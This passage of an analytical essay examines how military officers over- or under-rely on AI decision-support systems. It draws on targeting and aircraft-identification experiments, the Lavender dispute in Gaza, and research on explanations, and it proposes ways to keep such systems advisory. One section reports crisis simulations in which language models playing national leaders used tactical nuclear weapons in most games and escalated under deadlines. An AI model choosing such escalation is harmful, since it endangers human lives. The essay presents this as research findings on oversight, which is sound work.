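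People have died both when military crews acted on a system's wrong output and when they rejected a correct one. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot air-defense battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an incoming missile. The crew fired, and both airmen died. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

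In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported the warning as a false alarm. He relied partly on his expectation that a real first strike would involve far more missiles and partly on ground radar, which showed nothing, and both reasons came from outside the satellite system.

Following wrong advice is evidence of automation bias only if the person had some means of noticing the error. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a system is right 90 percent of the time, an officer alone would be right 60 percent of the time, and the officer cannot check the system's output. The officer's best policy is to follow every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

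A probability is hard to place in the table because a single outcome cannot prove it right or wrong. Researchers can instead compare the probability that a commander accepts with the probability that the evidence supports. In the invented blockade example, a commander who accepted 64.5 percent from the model that counts overlapping evidence twice would be overrelying on it. If the corrected model gave 17.9 percent and the commander held to the base rate of 1 percent, that would be underreliance.

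Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. A commander who expects the software to detect a blockade may stop looking at the port images and miss preparations that a rival has hidden from the software. The military experiments described below all tested how people respond to advice already on the screen, so none of them measured errors of omission.

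### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross recreated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

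*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by three researchers, including Shereshevsky, in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), but it disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

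The outcome reported in these accounts is whether participants approved a strike. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports how often they approved justified strikes or refused mistaken ones, so the published results do not show that anyone decided more accurately. The research question on the project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, is likewise whether people defer more to AI than to human analysts.

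Approval rates alone don't show whether an explanation improved officers' decisions. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 50 of 100 proposed by the system, and a detailed explanation raises the second figure to 60. The explanation corrected unreasonable distrust if the ten additional strikes hit legitimate targets, but it removed useful caution if they hit civilians.

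"Aversion" in this study therefore means that people treated the system less favorably than they treated human officers. That may be an error, or they may have trusted the human officers too much. A lower average approval rate also does not rule out automation bias, because people can be wary of a system in general and still miss the cases in which it is wrong. The study does show that a large group of military personnel did not simply defer to a machine, and that added detail changed how many strikes they approved. According to the abstract, the explanatory features also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, but this helps a commander mainly if they catch errors as a result.

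### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues measured whether participants answered correctly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had some university education.

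Participants did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change it. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

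The main comparison includes only AI advice from the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 percent and the public in 45.1 percent.

These percentages are shares of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the chance that a cadet would accept a given piece of wrong advice is higher than 3.9 percent. In a separate analysis of only the wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, AI background and practice scores, that chance was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets still accepted wrong advice about half as often as the public, although their figure has an uncertainty range of 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

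The figures for rejected advice are much weaker evidence. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant changed the first answer to match it. If a cadet's first answer was right, the algorithm gave the same answer and the cadet kept it, the study appears to have counted this as a rejection. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 519. The study's denominator is nearly the same, at 516, so it appears to include the rounds in which cadet and algorithm agreed from the start.

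If half of those 516 recommendations were right, the 229 recorded rejections would make up 89 percent of them. Cadets who identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly are unlikely to have rejected that many correct recommendations, so most of the recorded rejections were probably cadets keeping an answer that was already right. The same method would record a correct rejection when a cadet started with a wrong answer, the algorithm confirmed it and the cadet kept it, so the study may also understate how often people went along with wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

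Skill may also help explain the difference between the groups. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted analysis accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

The cadets also responded to how the experimenters described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, but whether it was described as human or AI made little difference. The public hardly reacted to either description. (The study's summary tables give overall rates of switching about twice as high as these, so the ratio is more informative than the levels.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and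 outside a laboratory it would be sensible to rely more on a well-tested system. But in this experiment, cadets complied more when told the adviser was well tested, even though the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions.

### Labeled video in Australia and trust ratings at US war colleges

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a more realistic simulation, funded by the Australian Army. In it, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached with either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. They could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed this only after positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips labeled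 objects, correctly or incorrectly, as image-recognition software would, and others had no labels.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the share of correct decisions. In the sharper footage of one series, the published estimates, read as a logistic model, imply that participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person carried a rifle but only 29 percent of the time when the person carried a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of the shots at people carrying cameras.

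Dobos and colleagues told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led participants to ignore them altogether. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because its 972 viewings were spread over several versions of the clips. Participants could see the person for themselves, and they trusted what they saw over the software. A commander trying to judge what a foreign government intends cannot do this.

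Studies of senior officers have so far mostly measured their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in randomly varied AI systems in a fictional war. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was also higher for intelligence collection than for strikes. Lushenko considers this evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. But the officers made no decisions with the systems, and he told them how precise each system was, which a commander would not know about a blockade warning.

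### The dispute over approval times in Gaza

These results are hard to reconcile with the best-known reports from an actual war. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The investigation drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts their claim that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval." The officers said the check mainly confirmed that the target was a man. That would catch some mistakes, but it could not show whether the man was a militant.

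The sources also described an internal assessment in which about one in ten identifications was wrong. Nobody outside the military has audited that figure.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In June 2024 it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that a person's inclusion in it did not make that person a lawful target. It also said that analysts using Gospel, which suggests buildings and other objects to attack, must investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorized officer's approval. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's position amid its complaints about *NAZA*, a film on the subject. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues instead that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally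 defensible decisions.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect." They attribute the way Lavender was used to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, finds the rival accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software gathers the data first, but they differ on how much analysis people do afterward.

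The testimony and the official description imply very different amounts of work. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each, an assumed figure for a modest independent investigation. But the 37,000 were people the system had marked, and the reports do not establish that officers reviewed or approved every one. Different units may also have followed different procedures, in which case both accounts could be accurate for some targets.

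Even a confirmed 20-second review would not by itself prove automation bias. An analyst may approve quickly because of overconfidence in the system, or because superiors have accepted its error rate and want more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to the organization when its procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training analysts to be more skeptical would do little about such a policy.

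Some of those who approved targets may not have known whether the intelligence came from an analyst or an algorithm. The NZ Herald reported that some officers had long worried that faster machine-assisted work concealed underlying flaws, and that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. Without that information, leaders can't apply the caution toward AI that *Black Box Warfare* found.

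The most useful evidence would be how many wrong suggestions analysts received and how many they rejected. No such figures are public for Lavender or Gospel.

### Why operations may differ from experiments

In the West Point experiment, about half of the advice was wrong. A fielded system that was wrong that often would not stay in use for long, and users of a system that is nearly always right get little practice at noticing mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who is alert through ten rounds may be much less alert after several hundred correct recommendations.

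Participants in experiments also know that someone is studying them. They have no superior asking for more targets, no colleagues under fire and no enemy they have been fighting for months. Refusing a simulated strike has no consequences for them, but an analyst who slows down a real operation may have to justify the delay. Some of these pressures would increase reliance on a system, while others might reduce it. For example, a person who expects blame for a wrong strike may check more carefully.

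Experimenters choose the cases that participants see, but in an operation, software may make that choice. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI selects the options that a commander then weighs.

Speed adds to these problems. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington argued that people may not be able to verify AI-generated targets fast enough. The West Point task also had time limits, but participants only had to compare three visible features with a guide. Checking a targeting recommendation may mean finding a second source, which takes longer than seven seconds.

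Commanders could rely on AI for strategic warning with better or worse judgment than analysts do for targeting. Blockade warnings would be rare, so a commander would have more time to consider each one than an analyst has for each name on a long list. But the commander would also have almost no experience of the system being right or wrong about blockades.

### Accuracy and agreement

Research on explanations outside the military has more often measured whether people reach the right answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the sentiment of product reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was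 right or wrong.

When people agree with an AI more often, it can look like better judgment. In this invented example, people without explanations follow 70 percent of the AI's correct advice and 50 percent of its wrong advice. Explanations raise both figures by 15 percentage points. The table shows how many of 100 yes-or-no decisions people get right.

| Share of advice that is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
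|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 66 | 75 |
| 20 percent | 54 | 45 |

The gap between how often people accepted good advice and how often they accepted bad advice stayed at 20 points, so the explanations did not help anyone distinguish the two. They raised accuracy in the first row only because most of the advice was right. The second row resembles a warning system for rare events, if users take each alert to mean that the event is coming. An explanation that helped in an experiment with a mostly accurate adviser therefore may not help with blockade warnings, most of which are false alarms.

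Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI tended to lower accuracy. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

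This suggests that human review doesn't always add safety. Where an AI forecasts better than an officer, the officer's corrections may on average make the forecast worse. Nobody has measured how accurately either one forecasts blockades, so it isn't clear which is better at it. Lushenko cites the meta-analysis as a reason to suspect that the trust officers consider justified may really be overreliance.

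Even experts can be misled by a faulty AI model that explains its predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73 percent of the time. A good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them.

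The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, these parts could be plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis. Although the clinicians had the images, the training and this visible clue, the explanations did not significantly reduce the damage done by the biased model. Their situation is closer to that of an officer with a faulty warning than most laboratory tasks are, but no serving officer has the experience with blockades that a clinician has with pneumonia.

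In some experiments, explanations did reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a correct answer. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves, and when a correct answer earned more money. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many explanations fail because checking them is as hard as doing the task.

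By this reasoning, a citation that an officer can read in a minute could help much more than a statement that the rival's rhetoric resembles that of past crises, because checking that statement means reading years of speeches.

Fluent written explanations from language models have the same weakness that Bansal and colleagues found in earlier kinds of explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources give people something to check, but they can mislead if an adversary has planted them.

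Explanations do not reliably reduce algorithm aversion either. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated a well-known experiment in which people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions. The new version added a model that displayed its logic. Being able to adjust the predictions again reduced aversion, but seeing the logic had a smaller effect than expected, and that effect was not statistically significant. *Black Box Warfare* found that added detail had a clearer effect on approval. The two studies differ in too many respects, including the participants, the task and the kind of detail, to show which result would hold for commanders.

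### Forecasting with a machine's help

A few experiments concern forecasts, which are closer to strategic warning than maze exits or X-rays are. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with a language-model assistant they could consult at will. One version followed the practices of superforecasters, and another was designed to give overconfident advice that neglected base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

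Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent compared with the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the gains were 41 percent for the good assistant and 29 percent for the flawed one. The good assistant's larger gain depends on that exclusion, which the researchers had not planned in advance.

The flawed assistant still improved users' forecasts, which is both encouraging and worrying. Users may have picked out its useful facts and arguments while discounting its numbers. Or they may have adopted its numbers too and still improved, because their own forecasts would have been even worse. Adopting such numbers would be more dangerous with a rare event like a blockade. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the reasons, because the stronger assistants combined them with predictions and conversation.

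In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) studied geopolitical forecasters who could see predictions from statistical models. They estimated how much weight the forecasters gave the models by comparing their forecasts with ones made without machine help. Most forecasters gave the models little weight. Only the best forecasters relied on them when the models could be expected to do well. The models were much weaker than today's systems, so people may give more weight to an AI with a strong public record.

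### Officers and explained warnings

No published experiment appears to have tested the decision in the blockade case by giving officers a strategic warning with an explanation and limited time to choose a response, when the researchers knew how well the evidence supported the warning. *Black Box Warfare* had military participants and explanatory detail, but it reported approval of strikes. The West Point and Australian studies used tasks with correct answers but gave no explanations. Most research on explanations used civilians and tasks with answers that someone could look up.

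Researchers could fill this gap without waiting for real blockades by writing fictional crises. They would set the base rate and the strength of each indicator, so they would know the correct probability. Some officers would receive the overstated 64.5 percent and others the corrected 17.9 percent. Within each group, half would see only the line about ships leaving port, and the other half would also see how the indicators overlap. A useful explanation would lower the first group's estimates without lowering the second's. If it lowered both, it would only have made the officers more skeptical.

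The researchers should also vary time pressure, because an officer with a day can ask for the exercise records that expose the overlap instead of relying only on what is on the screen, as an officer with ten minutes must. They would also need to record what the officers did besides choosing a response, such as asking for reconnaissance or alerting another headquarters.

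## How to keep a system advisory in practice

Nobody has yet tested officers on blockade warnings that come with explanations, but a headquarters that receives them can still organize its work so that staff have the means and time to reject a wrong one. Each safeguard takes time or attention, or gives up some of the software's benefits. Suppose the model that counts overlapping evidence twice has just produced its invented figure of 64.5 percent, when the same reports support only 17.9 percent. Staff have several chances to catch the error before the commander acts on it.

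### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The software can first show the analyst only the evidence, which here is the satellite images and the notice about the ferries. She records her own probability and a reason for it before the software shows its forecast of 64.5 percent. If she wrote 15 percent, the headquarters has reason to investigate the gap and may discover the double counting. If she had seen 64.5 percent first, she might have settled on 50 and never noticed a disagreement.

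In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this arrangement and two like it. Their 199 participants swapped ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before the advice appeared, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. People with these prompts to deliberate followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so users at a headquarters may switch the prompts off if they can choose their own settings.

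*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found less encouraging results among professionals, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Judging first did not lengthen the task, but it seems to have made people more attached to their own answers. A headquarters could guard against this by referring large disagreements between an analyst and the system to a second analyst, who has no earlier answer to defend.

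### What the warning screen shows

Analysts can challenge a probability more easily when they can see what went into it. For the corrected model, the screen would show the base rate of 1 percent (an invented figure), the rise to 17.9 percent when warships and ferries are observed, and the main alternative explanation, which is that the ships are taking part in an exercise. It would also list missing data, such as a port that no satellite has photographed for three days.

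The most useful addition to the screen may be the indicator that would change the decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a navy prepares relief crews before half of all blockades but in only 5 percent of the exercises that involve both a surge and ferries. Evidence of relief crews would raise the probability of a blockade from 17.9 to 68.6 percent, well above the 30 percent threshold for sending the fleet. If analysts searched thoroughly and found none, the probability would fall to 10.3 percent. Knowing this, the commander can send the reconnaissance flight to look for relief crews. But the extra detail would crowd the screen and, given the experiments on reliance, might make a wrong warning more persuasive.

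Intelligence agencies can compare rival explanations using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark where each piece of evidence conflicts with a hypothesis, then favor the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts. For example, warships leaving port are consistent with a blockade, an exercise or a bluff, so the table shows that this evidence doesn't help analysts choose among the three.

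Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced the tendency to favor evidence for existing beliefs, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Analysts trained in it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

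Counting conflicts leaves out base rates. In the invented example, neither the warships nor the ferries conflict with a blockade or an exercise, so the table ends in a tie, although an exercise is more than four times as likely. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that a simpler procedure worked better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 percent. A headquarters that already records first judgments could do the same with little extra work, although averaging cannot remove an error that all the analysts share.

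The system should sometimes decline to give a probability. Uncertainty about the base rate alone could put the corrected probability anywhere from 2.1 to 40 percent, and if the latest port images are also a week old, a precise figure would mislead. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a system that left uncertain wildlife images to people. People judged these images more accurately when they knew the AI had declined but could not see its prediction. In a headquarters, a busy officer may mistake a missing warning for an all-clear, so the screen has to show that the system declined and why. A rival who learns what makes the system decline may try to make it do so, for example by jamming the sensors.

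### Whether a second source is independent

Before the warning goes further, someone should look for a second source and check where that source got its information. In the invented example, a model that counted both the port authority's notice about the ferries and a newspaper article repeating it would apply the ferries' likelihood ratio of 2.4 twice, giving a probability of 34.4 percent instead of 17.9. The higher figure would be enough to send the fleet, even though the article added no new information.

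Intelligence agencies have made this kind of mistake without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts believed that several sources confirmed reports of mobile biological-weapons laboratories. Most of the reporting came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled another of the sources a fabricator.

Tracing reports to their origin can take hours. Agencies also hide their sources' identities, even from most of their own analysts, so two reports from the same person can look independent to the analyst comparing them. Someone with access to both files has to check whether the reports share a source.

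### Keeping the prediction apart from the options

When a commander sees a warning beside a ranked list of responses, discussion easily turns to which response is best before anyone has settled whether the warning is right. Showing the prediction first, and the options only after someone has accepted or revised it, keeps the two questions separate. British targeting practice similarly divides questions between advisers. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary website, a legal adviser addresses whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser addresses whether it would be wise.

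Recent crisis simulations give another reason for caution about machine-generated options. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under deadlines. This is worrying because armed forces would consult such software when time is short.

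*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models agreed on much of the general approach but differed on particular actions. The models' choices also varied from model to model and depended on whether the model first simulated a discussion among the players. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

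In these games the models made the decisions, whereas in a headquarters they would offer options that people could refuse. The results also depend on the scenarios and menus of actions that the researchers wrote, so they are poor evidence of how often a fielded system would recommend escalation. They do show that a model's options can be biased in a way that nobody intended. A commander who rejects the most aggressive option on such a list can still choose only from the rest of it. Staff can reduce the problem by writing some options themselves, always including waiting and further reconnaissance. This is slower than having the model generate them, which gives up some of the speed that armed forces buy the software for.

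### Force posture and dissent

Forces should not move on an alert alone. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air-defense command, and the screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes. By then, fighter jets and the president's emergency command aircraft had already taken off, though the president was not aboard.

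A headquarters can let alerts automatically trigger a short list of steps that a rival would not see and that staff can easily undo, such as pointing a satellite at a port. A named officer would have to order everything else, including canceling leave and delivering fuel. If the warning is right, the fleet may lose several hours of preparation under this rule.

Disagreement also has to reach the commander. In the first days of October 1973, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian military exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass them on to the headquarters of military intelligence. If each warning's file included every analyst's first judgment and any objections, and supervisors could not delete them, everyone who received the warning would also receive a paper like his. But analysts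 who fear blame may object to everything, and commanders may then stop reading the objections. Asking dissenters to name the evidence that would change their mind may make objections fewer and more useful.

### How workload defeats review

All these checks take time. In an invented example, four analysts work a 12-hour shift during which the software issues 200 alerts. Together they have 2,880 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each alert, which is enough to study the images and trace a report or two. If developers then add data sources and lower the alert threshold, the software may issue 2,000 alerts, and the analysts would have only 1.4 minutes for each. They would still approve or dismiss every alert, as the procedure requires, but they would no longer have time for the same checks.

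If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the analysts can now check only 192 of the 2,000 alerts. Even writing down a first judgment on every alert, at three minutes each, would take 100 hours, and the shift has only 48 hours of analyst time. The workload also surges, which the average doesn't show. If half of the quieter system's 200 alerts arrive within two hours, probably as a crisis is starting, the analysts have 4.8 minutes for each.

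Checking all 2,000 alerts properly would take 42 analysts per shift. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alerts but miss more real preparations. Software could group alerts about the same event, and if the 2,000 described only 150 events, the analysts would have 19.2 minutes for each. But a grouping error could hide the one report that mattered. Software could also rank the alerts so that people check the top 10 percent, but the ranking then determines which alerts nobody reads. To test the ranking, analysts could check a random 20 of the low-ranked alerts each shift, which would take five hours of work.

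### The Nellis planning trials

In its 2025 DASH trials, the US Air Force tested how much AI speeds up planning. In the second trial, human staff produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons for use in cloudy weather, a mistake that a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

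Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer would need 100 hours to review 6,000 solutions at one minute each.

The third trial had more impressive results. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley writes that AI tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, cautioned against reading too much into the comparison. The organizers had deliberately put the human planners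 under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. The planners also worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing so that its software could process them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model.

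The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, and the published results do not include the rate for the others. They also omit how many of the unworkable plans the human participants caught, which is the most important figure for judging whether the tools were advisory. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said she was skeptical at first but came to trust the system more, although some of its outputs were only "about 80% solutions." Her trust may have been justified, but nobody has published a test of whether it made her better or worse at finding what those outputs lacked.

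Planning problems are also easier to check than predictions of intent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey told a conference that operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like in narrow uses. Hardly anyone has that intuition for a blockade forecast. The Air Force continued its trials in 2026, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better human-machine teamwork in one of them.

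A second essay in War on the Rocks draws on Nellis to recommend smaller headquarters in which software produces most of the information and experienced officers challenge it. But it warns that officers may trust polished output they did not write, which an enemy could exploit with decoy formations and false signals. A staff that stops planning by hand may also be unable to do so when the network fails. The essay proposes trying this arrangement in a single headquarters first, which would also be a good place to compare decisions made with and without the software.

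### Speed against review

The argument against all this checking is that an enemy who skips it will act first. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than "imperfect alignment," though he was talking about the pace of the Pentagon's AI development, not the review of individual warnings. The argument against checking is hard to answer when missiles are already in flight, because a defender may have only minutes. According to the first War on the Rocks essay, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a figure widely cited for the American war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds per decision. That assumes one team makes all the decisions in turn; ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each.

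Strategic warning usually allows far more time. The commander's warning covers 30 days, and the 18 minutes that the best AI tools saved at Nellis are about 0.04 percent of that. A blockade might give much less notice than an invasion, which analysts expect to follow months of mobilization, because a navy already at sea for an exercise could begin a blockade within hours. Even then, the commander could review the evidence on the exercise in the preceding days and decide in advance what would justify sailing.

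The acceptable delay depends on how fast the commander's options get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five warnings at 64.5 percent results from double counting and that a review always catches the error. With the earlier costs, keeping the fleet in port saves 1.21 units in each of those cases, or an average of 0.24 per warning. In the other four cases the fleet should sail, and the delay makes it less effective. The review is worth doing if the delay reduces the fleet's effectiveness by less than about 5 percent. A six-hour review would probably pass that test if the fleet needs a week to reach the island, but not if the rival could close the last open port that night.

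The first War on the Rocks essay accepts that existing reviews cannot keep up with AI-assisted targeting and proposes using AI to improve them. A second system would challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person decides. This could catch errors that a tired reviewer would miss. But if both systems were trained on the same data, they may miss the same errors, and a recommendation that passes this check may look safer than it is.

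### Measuring whether people still reject wrong outputs

A system may stop being advisory as users get used to it, so a headquarters has to keep measuring whether they reject its errors. The most direct measure is the seeded-error test, which plants known false outputs in an exercise and counts how many the users reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Suppose staff reject 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59 to 87 percent. The examiners also have to count how many sound warnings the same people reject. If staff reject 75 percent of those too, they cannot tell good warnings from bad ones.

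A seeded-error test can make users look more alert than they are. The planted errors may be cruder than real ones, and people look harder when they expect a test. People also notice common things more reliably than rare ones, so a test with many planted errors will tend to overstate how alert users are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The false alarm of 1979 is a reason to keep planted data well away from live systems.

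Examiners can also give the same fictional crises to two randomly chosen groups of officers, one with the system's advice and one without. Comparing the groups' decisions shows whether the advice improves them, but not whether the system is merely advisory. In the earlier invented case, where the system is right 90 percent of the time and the officer 60 percent, an officer who approves everything gains 30 points of accuracy but catches none of the system's errors. Such a system may be well worth having, but a headquarters should not count on its officers as a safeguard.

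The time an analyst spends on each review is easy to record and shows when there was too little time for a proper check. Nobody can open a satellite image, find a second source and trace its origin in 20 seconds. A long review is weaker evidence that the analyst checked properly, because they may have been waiting for a slow network or taking a phone call. Short reviews aren't always careless either, since an expert may see at once that a "landing ship" is a tanker. If superiors set a minimum time, analysts can meet it by leaving the window open.

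The reversal rate is the share of outputs that people reject or change. A rate of zero is as ambiguous as a record of approving every warning, and even a plausible rate can mislead. If 50 of a system's 1,000 warnings are wrong and users reject 50, they may have rejected the wrong ones or 50 good ones. Finding out which requires a later audit of individual cases, and the audit may be inconclusive when a predicted blockade never happened.

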